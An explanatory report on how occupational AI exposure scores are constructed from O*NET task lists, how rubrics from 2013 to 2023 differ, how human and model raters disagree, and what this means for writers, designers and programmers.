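# Occupational exposure to AI: how the scores are made, which tasks remain hard, and what has happened to writers, designers and programmers

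## What an exposure score says about a job

An occupational exposure score estimates how much of an occupation's work artificial intelligence (AI) could do or speed up. Researchers usually take an official list of the occupation's tasks, judge whether AI could do or speed up each one, and report the share that qualify. An exposure index is a set of scores for many occupations, all made by the same method. Economists also built indices for earlier kinds of automation, but the index cited most in recent work appeared in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT.

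For that index, *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) counted a task as exposed if a system like ChatGPT, alone or with further software built around it, could at least halve the time a person needs for the task with no loss of quality. The paper estimates that about 80 per cent of US workers are in occupations where at least a tenth of the tasks meet this test, and 19 per cent are in occupations where more than half do. The occupation "Writers and Authors" scored 82.5 per cent, with tasks that need the further software counting half. The score is a share of the tasks listed for the occupation. A writer may do one of those tasks every morning and another twice a year, so the score does not measure the share of working hours exposed or predict how many writers will lose work.

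### Capability, use and consequences

AI's "impact" on a job can mean exposure, adoption, automation, augmentation, or a change in employment and pay. For example, suppose a copywriter writes product descriptions for an online shop. A language model can draft such a description in seconds, and most exposure scores try to measure this technical capability. Adoption is whether the copywriter or the shop actually uses a model for the task, which depends on habit, cost, company rules and trust in the output. If the manager has the model write the descriptions and stops sending them to the copywriter, the shop has automated the task. If the copywriter drafts with the model and produces three times as many descriptions, the model has augmented the copywriter's work. Neither outcome determines what happens to jobs and pay, because the shop might order far more descriptions now that they are cheaper,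 or it might keep one copywriter where it had three.

An exposure score does not show whether AI will help workers or replace them. Eloundou and colleagues define exposure "without distinguishing between labor-augmenting or labor-displacing effects", and they add that technical feasibility does not guarantee higher productivity or automation.

In August 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) supplemented its employment projections by rating the AI exposure of 831 occupations as low, moderate, high or very high. BLS states in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* that the ratings do not forecast employment, wages or productivity, or estimate how likely adoption is or how many workers AI will replace. The categories are also relative. BLS ranks occupations against each other within each of its five sources and groups them by rank, so an occupation could stay "moderate" for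 years while AI took on twice as much of its work, provided that other occupations' exposure also rose.

Three of BLS's five sources measure theoretical exposure, using ratings by people or models of what AI could do. The other two measure observed exposure by matching records of what people asked Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot to do with occupational tasks or activities. Observed scores are closer to real use, but they do not show who the user was. A shopkeeper who asks a chatbot for a slogan can leave much the same record as a copywriter who does. BLS points out that these scores do not directly show whether workers in a given occupation used AI on the job.

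### The technology under the scores

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to produce more text, including computer code, in response to instructions. An agent is a language model that works through many steps by itself, using tools such as a browser, a file system and other programs, whereas a plain chatbot stops after answering. An image generator makes or edits pictures from a description or other pictures.

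As of December 2026, the strongest language models write fluent prose in almost any register and write long programs that run. Working as agents, they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and teams of agents can work on large projects. Image generators turn a short written brief into a polished picture. They can include legible text and change one part of an existing image while leaving most of the rest unchanged.

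Most exposure scores in circulation are based on much weaker AI. BLS dates the AI behind its three theoretical sources to mid-2023 at the latest. The rubric that Eloundou and colleagues gave their raters described models of the GPT-3.5 family, which ran ChatGPT at its launch, though it also allowed for software that people might build on top of them. Eloundou and colleagues counted image capabilities only as part of that additional software, and BLS notes that most of its sources leave out image and video generation. A graphic designer's score from such a source therefore mainly reflects what a text model could do for a designer.

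### Jobs as lists of tasks

The idea that a job is a bundle of tasks comes from labour economics. David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave it its modern form in 2003, in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*. They argued that computers take over tasks a person can do by following explicit rules, such as routine bookkeeping, and make people more productive at tasks for which nobody can write down the rules, such as solving unfamiliar problems or persuading a customer. The effect of computers on a job would therefore depend on its mix of tasks.

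On that view, copywriting, design and much of programming looked like work that computers would help with. Language models make that division less useful because they produce prose and code without anyone spelling out the rules. In the data of Eloundou and colleagues, occupations that depend more on writing or programming skill tend to have higher exposure. Whether a task follows explicit rules is no longer a good way to classify it, and researchers have gone back to judging tasks one at a time.

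Exposure scores depend on a list of what each job involves, and in the United States nearly everyone uses the Occupational Information Network (O*NET). This public Department of Labor database describes the tasks, skills, abilities and working conditions of more than 900 occupations. *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System* (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026), a review by O*NET's own researchers, examined 19 major studies of AI and work. It found that most relied heavily on O*NET data, whether they measured exposure, the potential for automation or augmentation, or actual use. Any fault in the database is therefore likely to affect many indices, which makes agreement between two of them weaker evidence than it looks.

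A task statement is one sentence describing one piece of work. Under O*NET's written procedure, analysts research, draft and revise the statements mainly from online sources, which is quicker and cheaper than surveying workers. Workers in the occupation, or experts on it, then rate each statement for relevance, importance and frequency. In its request to renew the surveys, O*NET reported that response rates had declined among both workplaces and employees, and said it had enlarged its samples and made more use of experts to compensate.

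The ratings divide the statements into core and supplemental tasks. According to O*NET's *Task Statements*, a file of 18,796 statements that each belong to exactly one occupation, a core task has a relevance of at least 67 per cent and a mean importance of at least 3.0. Some indices give core tasks double weight. A task can be rated important and still be supplemental. O*NET's website shows importance on a scale from 0 to 100, on which the cut-off is 50. Among the 17 statements in O*NET's *Computer Programmers*, "Develop Web sites" has an importance of 56 and training subordinates has 63, higher than four of the core tasks. Both are supplemental, so they must have fallen short on relevance, meaning that too few programmers do them, although those who do consider them important.

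The core tasks of programmers include these:

- "Correct errors by making appropriate changes and rechecking the program" (importance 85)
- "Consult with managerial, engineering, and technical personnel to clarify program intent" (76)

For designers, O*NET's *Graphic Designers* has 19 statements, some of them showing their age:

- "Key information into computer equipment to create layouts for client or supervisor" (93, the highest of all)
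- "Confer with clients to discuss and determine layout design" (82)
- "Mark up, paste, and assemble final layouts to prepare layouts for printer" (78)

In 2024, the 20 statements in O*NET's *Writers and Authors* included:

- "Vary language and tone of messages based on product and medium"
- "Write fiction or nonfiction prose", followed by examples from short stories to essays
- "Present drafts and ideas to clients"

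Raters must interpret these task descriptions before scoring them. Few designers have pasted up a layout by hand in decades, so a rater must decide what current work the phrase refers to before judging whether AI could halve the time it takes. The description that mentions fiction and nonfiction prose covers both novels and short articles, so raters have to give them a single rating.

O*NET also lists detailed work activities, which are more general than tasks and can apply to several occupations. Eloundou and colleagues worked with 2,087 of these activities, while the release they used had 19,265 tasks. "Confer with clients to determine needs", for example, is listed for graphic designers as well as for writers and authors. Rating activities takes less work than rating tasks, because one rating applies to many occupations, but it can hide differences in how each occupation does the activity.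 Eloundou and colleagues give the example of "Execute sales or other financial transactions", which covers both gambling cage workers, who cash cheques for patrons in person, and online merchants, who do the equivalent entirely at a computer.

O*NET revises this data piecemeal. Release 31.0, dated August 2026 in O*NET's *What's New?*, added or updated task ratings for 205 occupations, according to its release notes. The other occupations kept their existing ratings.

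### Where the official titles divide the trades

Official statistics on employment and pay also group workers by occupation, but the official occupations do not match what people call themselves. This causes problems with the figures for writers, designers and programmers.

The official occupation "Computer Programmers" covers people who write and test code, and O*NET describes them as working "from specifications drawn up by software and web developers". "Software Developers", a separate and much larger occupation, work out what users need and design the software to meet it. Many people do both. Job titles don't reliably separate the two occupations either, since O*NET's sample of titles for programmers includes "Java Developer". A fall in the number of computer programmers could therefore mean that fewer people write software, or that employers have moved the coding into jobs that count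 as software development.

The occupation "Writers and Authors" largely covers advertising work, although its name suggests novelists. Ten of the 20 statements mention advertising, marketing or the promotion of products, and most of the sample job titles are types of copywriter. Technical writers, editors and reporters are separate occupations.

O*NET lists novelists and poets under *Poets, Lyricists and Creative Writers*, an occupation with its own tasks, such as developing plots and characters and giving public readings. An exposure index can therefore score them separately from other writers. Eloundou and colleagues did this, and their human raters judged 68.8 per cent of creative writers' tasks exposed to a language model with no extra software. The official pay and employment figures printed with those tasks cannot be used to check the score, because they cover all writers and authors,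 including copywriters.

Designers are spread more widely across the classification. "Graphic Designers" covers logos, packaging, page layout and similar commercial work. "Web and Digital Interface Designers", who plan how a site or an app looks and responds, are grouped with the computer occupations. Illustrators are counted as fine artists, along with painters and sculptors, although "Technical Illustrator" is one of the sample titles for graphic designers. Someone who draws book covers one month and app icons the next could reasonably be placed in any of the three.

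### What the lists leave out

Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their scores depend heavily on the task lists. They write that it is unclear how far occupations can be broken down entirely into tasks, and whether the approach systematically misses skills that competent work tacitly requires. If the breakdown does not validly represent how people do most of the work in an occupation, "our exposure analysis would largely be invalidated". Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Exposure Scores* that policy studies reusing the scores have often left out such caveats.

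O*NET's task lists fit some jobs better than others. A production artist who prepares files for print all day probably does work close to what O*NET describes. The fit gets worse as more of the job consists of work that is hard to list as tasks.

A list of tasks can miss tacit knowledge, which is what a competent worker knows but cannot fully put into words. An experienced programmer has a sense of which part of an old system is dangerous to change. A designer learns that a certain client asks for bolder work but rejects anything bolder than last year's brochure. Lund and colleagues argue that a list captures only what someone can itemise and misses what connects the items, including judgement, trust and relationships. This is a good reason to distrust a high score, but it does not show that the true figure is lower. Language models also learn a great deal that nobody has written down as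 a rule, and a list cannot show whether they have learned the particular knowledge a job needs.

The task lists also leave out the order of the work and how tasks depend on each other. For programmers, clarifying what a program is for, writing it, running trials and correcting errors are listed and rated separately. But if the programmer has misunderstood the purpose, the code will be wrong even if it is written in a tenth of the time. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks must come before others, and BLS says that all five of its sources treat the parts of an occupation as independent. An unexposed task that is a minor extra therefore lowers a score as much as an equally weighted one that everything else has to wait for, though the economic effect can be very different.

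AI also creates new work for people. Those who use these systems write instructions for them, compare drafts, look for invented facts and test code that they did not write. *Identification of Emerging Tasks in the O*NET System* (Klein, Pontikes and colleagues, 2025) describes how O*NET adds tasks. Workers and experts write in suggestions when they answer a survey, and O*NET develops some of these into new statements, which it includes in later surveys for rating. This process is slow. In release 29.2, O*NET's list of emerging tasks had no entries for computer programmers, graphic designers or writers and authors. Editors had two entries, both based on responses from 2017. One was about answering questions from the public, and the other added headlines to the list of things editors write. Release 31.0 added or updated emerging tasks for 49 occupations, so the gap may have narrowed.

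O*NET has tried a faster way to add tasks to its database. *Adding Drone-Specific Tasks to the O*NET Database* (Lewis, Gregory and Morris, 2025) describes a pilot in which ChatGPT proposed tasks involving drones, and analysts and subject experts then checked them.

Some of the new work does fit existing task descriptions. Programmers already "review" programs, and writers already edit "existing written material". But the ratings for these tasks stay the same when the work changes. A rater who decided in 2023 that a model could halve the time for correcting errors was presumably thinking of a person's errors. Finding the faults in several thousand lines of code that an agent produced overnight is different work, but the task list describes both in the same sentence.

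None of the 19 task statements for graphic designers or the 20 for writers and authors covers finding a client, agreeing a price or getting paid. The statements do include some work with clients, such as designers conferring with them and writers presenting drafts to them. A copywriter on an agency's staff can leave finding clients and handling payment to colleagues, but many writers and designers are freelancers, who can't.

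The data cover the self-employed poorly in other ways too. O*NET lists "Freelance Copywriter" and "Freelance Writer" as sample job titles, but its main survey method reaches workers through their employers, and O*NET's *Supporting Statement Part B* (2018) describes the target population as a subset of employees. The government figures on employment, pay and demographics that Eloundou and colleagues joined to their scores also cover mainly people who are not self-employed. Both the descriptions of work and the head counts that researchers set beside them therefore lean towards staff jobs. An illustrator whose commissions fall from forty to fifteen in a year has lost most of their living, but that loss does not change a count of employees.

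## Deciding what counts as a task AI can do

Scoring a task list requires a rule for deciding which tasks AI can do. Researchers have written several such rules since 2013, and they differ considerably even though they share the word "exposure". One rule counts a job only if a machine could take over all of it, while another counts a task if a chatbot would halve the time it takes. Each rule also reflects the AI of its time, so an occupation can look safe in one index and exposed in the next even though the work has not changed.

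### Whole jobs and single activities

In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) tried to identify which occupations computers could take over completely. Working with machine-learning researchers, they read the O*NET descriptions of 70 occupations and asked whether each job's tasks could be "sufficiently specified, conditional on the availability of big data", for "state of the art computer-controlled equipment" to perform them. They labelled an occupation 1 if they judged all of its tasks automatable and 0 otherwise. They then fitted a statistical model relating these labels to nine O*NET ratings, such as manual dexterity and negotiation, and used it to estimate a probability of automation for 702 occupations.

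Occupations with 47 per cent of US employment had a probability of computerisation of 0.7 or higher. Frey and Osborne were estimating what might become technically possible over "perhaps a decade or two", not forecasting that these jobs would disappear. They left out wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public resistance. Because the labels were all or nothing, the method also could not account for computers taking over only part of a job.

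Two of the nine ratings, originality and knowledge of the fine arts, stood for creative intelligence, which Frey and Osborne treated as an obstacle to automation. They thought the hard part was defining, precisely enough for a program, what makes a picture or a joke good, because people disagree about this and change their minds. They considered novelty less difficult, since programs could already draw pictures and compose music in the style of known composers. They concluded that computers were unlikely to take over highly creative occupations in the coming decades.

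Language models and image generators got round that obstacle by learning from enormous numbers of examples, so nobody had to write down what makes a slogan catchy. Developers then adjusted the models using people's judgements of the results. People still disagree about what is good, and a client offered forty logos may like none of them, but this no longer prevents a machine from producing competent ones.

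Frey and Osborne's predictions were more accurate for programming. They expected algorithms trained on large collections of code to write programs to a person's specification, and eventually to do it better than human programmers. But none of the nine ratings covers writing code, so this expectation could affect the probabilities only through the 70 hand-made labels.

Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018), in *What Can Machines Learn and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, scored individual work activities instead of whole jobs. They had people on a crowdsourcing site rate O*NET's detailed work activities against 23 statements, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Ten people rated each activity, according to the project's slides, *Using Big Data to Understand the Workforce*. The ratings gave each activity a score for "suitability for machine learning", with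 no cut-off for what a machine can do. An activity with a 3.6 is more suitable than one with a 3.2, but a machine may be unable to do either.

One criterion was whether people could record a task's inputs and outputs well enough for a machine to learn how one leads to the other. This fits the machine learning of 2018, when a typical system learned a single job from thousands of past cases. Credit authorisers, whose work leaves that kind of record, were among the five highest-scoring occupations. The criterion counts against work with no agreed measure of success, such as writing an essay. It matters less for a language model, which can attempt an essay without examples from the person who commissioned it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote that the rubric would need updating as the technology changed.

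Scores varied much less across occupations than across tasks, with standard deviations of 0.11 and 0.31 respectively. Most jobs mixed tasks suited to AI with tasks that were not, and few if any consisted entirely of suitable tasks. The researchers therefore expected employers to redesign jobs more often than eliminate them. The finding also supports judging tasks separately, because a job's average score hides most of the variation.

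### Patents and abilities

Michael Webb, an economist then at Stanford University, used patents as evidence of what AI could do. According to Brookings' *How patents can tell us what jobs AI is poised to disrupt*, Webb extracted 8,000 verb-object pairs from 16,400 patents. Webb then looked for the same pairs in job descriptions. For example, a programmer's task that mentions detecting errors counts as more exposed if patents also mention detecting errors.

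This method doesn't rely on raters' opinions of what AI can do, but it depends heavily on wording. *The Impact of AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations* (2023), a later study that also uses patents, notes that matching verbs and nouns this way has limitations. A patent shows that someone sought protection for an invention, not that the invention works, so some matches will push a score too high. General-purpose AI has the opposite effect and pushes scores too low, because the inventors of a better language model have no reason to list slogans, press releases and every other kind of text it might write.

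*How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2023) builds on a method the same researchers published in 2018 and 2021. The method is based on the abilities a job requires rather than its tasks. O*NET describes each occupation by 52 abilities, such as oral expression, inductive reasoning and arm-hand steadiness. Survey respondents judged how closely each ability was related to each of ten AI applications, including language modelling, translation, image recognition and image generation.

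Adding up an ability's ten relatedness ratings gives its exposure, *A*. The score of an occupation is then the average exposure of its abilities, weighted by how prevalent (*L*) and how important (*I*) each ability *j* is in occupation *k*:

$$\text{Exposure}_k = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{52} A_j \, L_{jk} \, I_{jk}}{\sum_{j=1}^{52} L_{jk} \, I_{jk}}$$

As an invented example, suppose a job needs only two abilities. Written expression has an exposure of 0.9 and a combined weight of 3, and arm-hand steadiness has an exposure of 0.1 and a combined weight of 1. The job scores (0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1) / 4 = 0.7. If the weights were swapped, it would score 0.3.

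For the language version, Felten and colleagues used only the ratings for language modelling and dropped the other nine applications. The new scores had a correlation of 0.979 with the old ones, but telemarketers replaced genetic counsellors at the top of the ranking, followed by university teachers of English, foreign languages and history. *Occupational Heterogeneity in Exposure to Generative AI* (2023), by the same three researchers, adds a version for image generation, the technology that matters most to designers. Few other indices score it separately.

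The ratings measure whether AI is related to an ability, not how good AI is at it. Language modelling was already related to written expression when the models wrote nonsense. The ratings therefore go out of date more slowly than an estimate of time saved, but they cannot rise as the models improve.

Creativity has opposite effects in the two approaches. In *Generative AI Requires Broad Labor Policy Considerations*, published in Communications of the ACM, Felten and colleagues report that occupations are more exposed to generative AI when they rely more on creative abilities, including originality. For Frey and Osborne, originality made automation less likely. Both could be right, because AI can contribute to much of the work in an occupation that is still hard to hand over entirely.

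The ability scores are still in use. A 2025 Federal Reserve research note applied the language and image versions to college majors. BLS uses the older version, based on all ten applications, as one of the sources for its exposure categories.

### The rubric based on halved time

Eloundou and colleagues, whose paper later appeared in *Science*, returned to tasks and asked about time. Their raters imagined a worker of average expertise who has a laptop, the usual software, any tools the task mentions and OpenAI's most powerful language model. The model in the instructions takes in and produces text. It can handle about 2,000 words of context and knows no facts from the past year unless the worker supplies them. Raters then put each task into one of four classes:

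- E0, no exposure: the model cannot cut the time by at least half at equal quality. Tasks that need a high degree of human interaction, such as demonstrations in person, also belong here.
- E1, direct exposure: the model alone can cut the time by at least half. Examples are writing or editing text and code to instructions, translating, and summarising documents of medium length.
- E2, exposure through further software: the model alone may not be enough, but it is "easy to imagine" software built on it that would halve the time. Such software might summarise longer documents, look up recent facts or search a company's records.
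- E3, exposure through images: the worker would save significant time with the model and a system that can view, caption and create pictures. That system cannot take in video or read precise measurements from an image.

Together, E2 and E3 make up software-dependent exposure, and Eloundou and colleagues merged them in all their analyses.

The rubric came with solved examples that show how the classes were meant to work. Repairing equipment is E0 because most of the work must be done by hand. Applying theoretical expertise to create new technology, which computer scientists do, is E1. Booking a restaurant table is E2, although according to the explanation, booking services already automate this and it is unclear what a language model would add. Prescribing medication is also E2 because the model can suggest diagnoses and write the prescription, even though a person must make the final decision.

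### Which way each assumption pushes the score

The rubric assumes early-2023 capabilities, so the directly exposed share is too low as a description of AI today. Under the 2,000-word limit, finding a fault in a large program required software that people had yet to build. Current agents search the whole program, edit several files and run the tests. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) therefore redefines the four classes for agents.

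Eloundou and colleagues call the threshold of 50 per cent "somewhat arbitrary". They chose it because raters could interpret it easily, and they set it fairly high because they expected real savings to fall short of the estimates. Savings below the threshold don't count towards a job's score. If a job has ten equally long tasks and AI cuts the time for each by 40 per cent, the job scores zero, although the worker saves 40 per cent of the day. If AI instead halves the time for four of the tasks and does nothing for the rest, the job scores 40 per cent, but the worker saves only 20 per cent of the day. The score also treats all savings above the threshold alike, so a task that AI cuts to half its usual time counts the same as one it cuts to a few seconds.

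The rubric defines equal quality to mean that a third party, usually the recipient of the work, "would not notice or care about LLM assistance". This definition can raise or lower the score. Raters who consider only what the recipient would notice will count too many tasks as exposed, because recipients often cannot see what is wrong. A shop owner cannot tell whether the code behind a new website leaks customers' addresses, and an editor may not spot an invented quotation until the person quoted complains. But some recipients do care whether an LLM was used. A literary magazine may reject a story because a model wrote it, however good the story is, and a strict rater would then have to choose E0. A task also does not count as exposed if an LLM improves the work without saving time.

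The estimates depend heavily on whether they count software that did not yet exist. By the human ratings, only 3 per cent of US workers are in occupations where the language model alone exposes more than half of the tasks. The figure rises to as much as 49 per cent if the imagined software and the image systems count in full. The most quoted estimate, 19 per cent, lies between the two because it gives half weight to tasks that need the imagined software or the image systems.

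In 2023, this credit made the scores too high for the tools then on sale. Developers have since built much of the software that the raters had to imagine. Chatbots can now search the web, read long documents and connect to a company's files. Half weight is therefore too low for some E2 tasks, but it is still too high for others, such as those where the software would have to work with a firm's thirty-year-old accounts system.

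The rubric's treatment of images lowers designers' scores. Creating or editing an image to instructions can never count as E1, however well a system does it, so the core of a designer's work gets at most half weight in the middle measure and none in the measure that counts only direct exposure. Unsurprisingly, graphic designers had some of the most variable scores in the study. The E3 instructions create a small bias in the other direction. They require a "significant reduction" in time rather than a halving, so a lenient rater could accept image tasks that would fail the test applied to text.

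The rubric is strict about physical work, which was reasonable in 2023. Work with other people is harder to classify. In-person demonstrations are E0, but the solved examples class contract negotiation as E2, on the grounds that each side could write down its position and give it to a model, although many people would have to accept this new way of working. A designer's meeting with a client could go into either class. E0 ignores the help a model can give with preparation, notes and follow-up, but E2, which produces a higher score, assumes that the client would be happy to write to a machine.

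The rubric leaves out cost, law and liability, so its scores are too high as a guide to actual use. Prescribing, for example, can count as exposed even where a doctor must approve every result. Similarly, a bank may forbid its programmers to send code to an outside company, and a newspaper is responsible for a libel even if AI drafted it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also state that their own rubric covers technical feasibility and leaves out economic, organisational, legal and cultural influences. Frey and Osborne add that firms may not bother with labour-saving inventions where labour is cheap, so people may keep doing a low-paid task long after a machine could do it.

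### Scores from 2023 in studies from 2026

Lund and colleagues at Cohere Labs, the research arm of an AI company, examine what happens when researchers keep using the scores of Eloundou and colleagues, following the scores through a sample of studies from 2024 to 2026 by universities, companies, research organisations and governments. They regard the scores as a real contribution to method. But they object to policy studies using the scores to decide which workers need protection and which regions are at risk, because the scores cannot show either.

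Lund and colleagues illustrate AI's progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests. The best models have risen by about 26 per cent on this index since the exposure scores appeared. That figure is hard to interpret because it does not mean that AI can do 26 per cent more tasks. It probably also understates the change for direct exposure, because Lund and colleagues measure from GPT-4 and the rubric described older models.

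AI has improved more at some tasks than at others, so old scores can rank occupations in the wrong order as well as being too low. This is a problem even for the many studies that need only the order. Interpreters and translators already had the highest direct exposure of any occupation in the human ratings, so their score had little room to rise. Programmers have since gained agents that work through whole projects, and designers have gained image generators that follow detailed instructions. An index from 2023 is therefore likely to place both too low relative to translators.

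Repeating the ratings with newer models does not settle the matter. Lund and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Yin and co-authors, who applied the original rubric with three later models and found a 3.6-fold difference in average exposure. The ratings differed most for supervisory jobs and for jobs that combine mental and physical work. Lund and colleagues point out that judgement and relationships matter a great deal in these jobs, and that policymakers most need reliable figures for them.

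The scores are also harder to use outside the United States, because researchers have to match American occupations to local ones. A Danish study was limited to occupations with a clean match, and a British one had to rely on the assumption that similar titles meant similar work.

Lund and colleagues also describe two attempts to improve on these methods. Dominski and Lee rate occupations against five stages of AI, from narrow machine learning to agents, so readers can choose which stage to measure exposure against. Shao and co-authors asked 1,500 workers about 844 tasks, and recorded both whether AI could do each task and whether workers wanted it to. Some tasks were feasible but unwanted, and for those, exposure scores are likely to overstate adoption.

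Definitions also become less strict when they are summarized. In their opening summary, Lund and colleagues describe exposure as the percentage of tasks that a language model tool "can assist with", and only later state that the tool must halve the time a task takes. Without that condition, almost any office task would count as exposed.

### One task from each trade

Three of the O*NET tasks quoted earlier show how much the verdict on a task depends on the definition. The designer's task is to "key information into computer equipment to create layouts". The writer's is to vary the language and tone of messages to suit the product and the medium. The programmer's is to correct errors by changing the program and checking it again. The table applies four of the definitions to these tasks as worded, so its verdicts are not the researchers' own labels. It omits Webb's method, which would require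 a search of the patents.

| Task | Fully automatable, given enough data (2013) | Suitable for machine learning (2018) | Related to AI through abilities (2023) | Time at least halved (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer: create layouts | Yes for keying in a finished plan, no for devising one | Doubtful, as there is no agreed measure of a good layout | Mainly through image generation | E3 |
| Writer: vary language and tone | No, as nobody can specify the right tone | Yes if sales or clicks show which version worked, otherwise doubtful | Strongly, through language modelling | E1 |
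| Programmer: correct errors | Finding errors yes, repairing them not yet | Yes, as tests show whether a repair worked | Only indirectly, through reasoning | E1, or E2 for a long program |

The verdicts differ most for the writer. In 2013, the need to judge tone was a reason to think that a computer could not do the task. Ten years later, the same task was a clear case of direct exposure, because rewriting text to instructions is first on the rubric's list for E1. The 2018 verdict depends on whether the data a machine would need exists, rather than on the writing itself. For example, an online shop that tests two versions of an advertisement has that data, unlike a charity that sends out one letter a year.

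The designer's score depends heavily on how the rater reads the sentence. "Key information" sounds like typing, which computers could have taken over long ago, while "create layouts" sounds like design. The reading matters less under the 2023 rubric, because a system that edits images from instructions could help with either. But the rubric puts the task in E3, where it gets less weight than the writer's task even if AI saves the same amount of time on both.

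The programmer's task is at least partly exposed under all four definitions, but for different reasons. Frey and Osborne pointed to software that already detected bugs with a reliability people were unlikely to match. Under the 2018 criterion, the reason is that a program either passes or fails its tests. The ability scores are the least informative here because O*NET classes programming as a skill rather than one of the 52 abilities, so a programmer's exposure has to come from general abilities such as inductive reasoning.

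The definitions also produce different scores across the whole economy. Eloundou and colleagues used a regression to measure how each earlier measure relates to their scores when the others are held constant. Suitability for machine learning had a clear positive relationship with the new scores. The ability scores had almost no relationship with them, and Frey and Osborne's probabilities had a negative one with the scores based on human ratings. Together, the earlier measures and wages left between 28 and 40 per cent of the variation in the new scores unexplained.

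## Rating the tasks and adding them up

Raters must apply the rubric to each of the nearly 19,000 tasks in O*NET. Researchers have used crowd workers, annotators with experience at AI companies and, increasingly, language models for this. These raters often disagree. Researchers must also combine the ratings into one figure per occupation, and a single choice about how to do this can double the number of American workers who count as exposed.

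### People as raters

Crowd workers supplied the ratings for some of the older indices, including the one by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. According to BLS, Felten and colleagues also used them, through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Crowd workers are a cheap source of many opinions on each item, which can then be averaged, but they may know little about AI or the occupation.

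Eloundou and colleagues wanted raters who knew what language models could do, so they labelled a large sample of tasks and activities themselves and hired annotators who had already reviewed GPT models' output for OpenAI. The researchers rated the activities that plainly required physical work or manual dexterity, and left the rest to the annotators.

Raters who know the models well may not know the jobs. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their raters came from a narrow range of occupations and may have misjudged how well a model would do unfamiliar work. They write that good labels require people who do the job or know it in depth. For example, a rater who has never prepared a brochure for print may think a layout is finished because it looks finished.

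The annotators also worked mainly from O*NET's general activities, usually without knowing which occupations each activity belonged to. The researchers later collected extra labels for tasks with significant disagreement.

### How far GPT-4 agreed with people

Eloundou and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate every task, this time paired with its occupation. They adjusted the wording of the rubric to bring GPT-4's ratings closer to a set of human labels, so its agreement with people comes partly from that adjustment. The table shows how often GPT-4 and people gave a task the same rating, and how closely their ratings correlated (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). It also compares GPT-4's ratings under two slightly different wordings of the rubric.

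| Measure | GPT-4 and people: same rating | Correlation | GPT-4 under two wordings: same rating | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct exposure only | 80.8% | 0.22 | 91.1% | 0.61 |
| Software-dependent exposure at half weight | 65.6% | 0.59 | 76.0% | 0.71 |
| Software-dependent exposure at full weight | 82.1% | 0.65 | 82.4% | 0.68 |

On the middle measure, which most studies use, people and GPT-4 disagreed on about a third of the tasks. The 80.8 per cent agreement on direct exposure is the weakest result, because most of it could have arisen by chance. People marked about 15 per cent of tasks as directly exposed, and GPT-4 marked about 14 per cent. Two raters marking those shares at random would agree on about 75 per cent of tasks, because both would leave most tasks unmarked. With software-dependent exposure at full weight, random agreement would be only about 50 per cent, so the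 actual figure of 82.1 per cent is well above chance. People and GPT-4 largely agreed on which tasks AI could speed up with the right software, but they differed widely on what a chatbot could already do alone.

Small changes in the rubric's wording also affected the scores. GPT-4's average score for an occupation was 0.33 under one version and 0.26 under the other, while the human average was 0.29.

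Agreement is better for whole occupations because some of the errors on individual tasks cancel out, though errors in the same direction do not. When software-dependent tasks counted fully, people rated 15 occupations as completely exposed, compared with 86 for GPT-4. Eloundou and colleagues noticed that people and GPT-4 both had trouble rating meetings and negotiations, where several people would have to change their habits before AI could help. Both also had trouble with tasks where a rule or custom calls for human judgement, and with tasks that older technology already does.

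Eloundou and colleagues present the human ratings as their main results but say that neither these nor GPT-4's ratings are the definitive truth. Later researchers have often preferred GPT-4's. The Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* points out that most of the headline studies of AI and jobs rest on a single set of scores produced by GPT-4.

### The same rubric with newer models

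If GPT-4 was a good judge, other strong models should give similar answers. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) tested this in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* by giving GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 the same rubric and tasks. Average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51, which is the 3.6-fold spread that Lund and colleagues cite. Pairs of models gave the same label to between 57 and 73 per cent of tasks.

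The gaps are larger for some occupations. According to the Financial Times, GPT-4 scored economists as 10 per cent exposed, GPT-5 put them at just over 50 per cent and Claude at 80 per cent. *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, an article about the study from Yin's own university, Northwestern, reports that one model rated 3 per cent of occupations as high-risk and another rated 51 per cent as high-risk. It adds that the models' rankings of occupations barely correlate. Many employment studies rely on such rankings, and Yin and colleagues found that changing the rater could even reverse the sign of an estimated effect on employment.

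Newer models may give higher scores because their training data covers more recent AI. That could explain why GPT-5 rated tasks as about twice as exposed as GPT-4 did, and if so, the higher scores would be more useful. More recent training data cannot explain much of the gap between Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, which both date from 2025. The Financial Times suggests that these two models interpret the question differently. Claude rated chief executives and factory supervisors as highly exposed because it treated managing people as something AI can do, while Gemini gave the same jobs very low scores. The rubric is unclear about work with other people, so it allows both readings.

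Yin and colleagues also object that the method is circular, because it uses AI to rate what AI can do. The criticism is fair, but the human annotators also gave opinions about what AI could do, without testing the models on the tasks.

Some of the instability can come from how many tasks a model rates at once. A model usually gives the same answer when it sees the same question twice. *The Delegation Divide* (2026), which rates how far people could hand tasks to AI agents, had two Claude models rate 100 tasks a second time. Their agreement with their own earlier ratings was 0.97 and 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But when the models rated 25 tasks per request instead of one, agreement with the single-task ratings dropped to 0.60 and 0.56. A researcher who batches tasks to save money can therefore get a different index from the same model.

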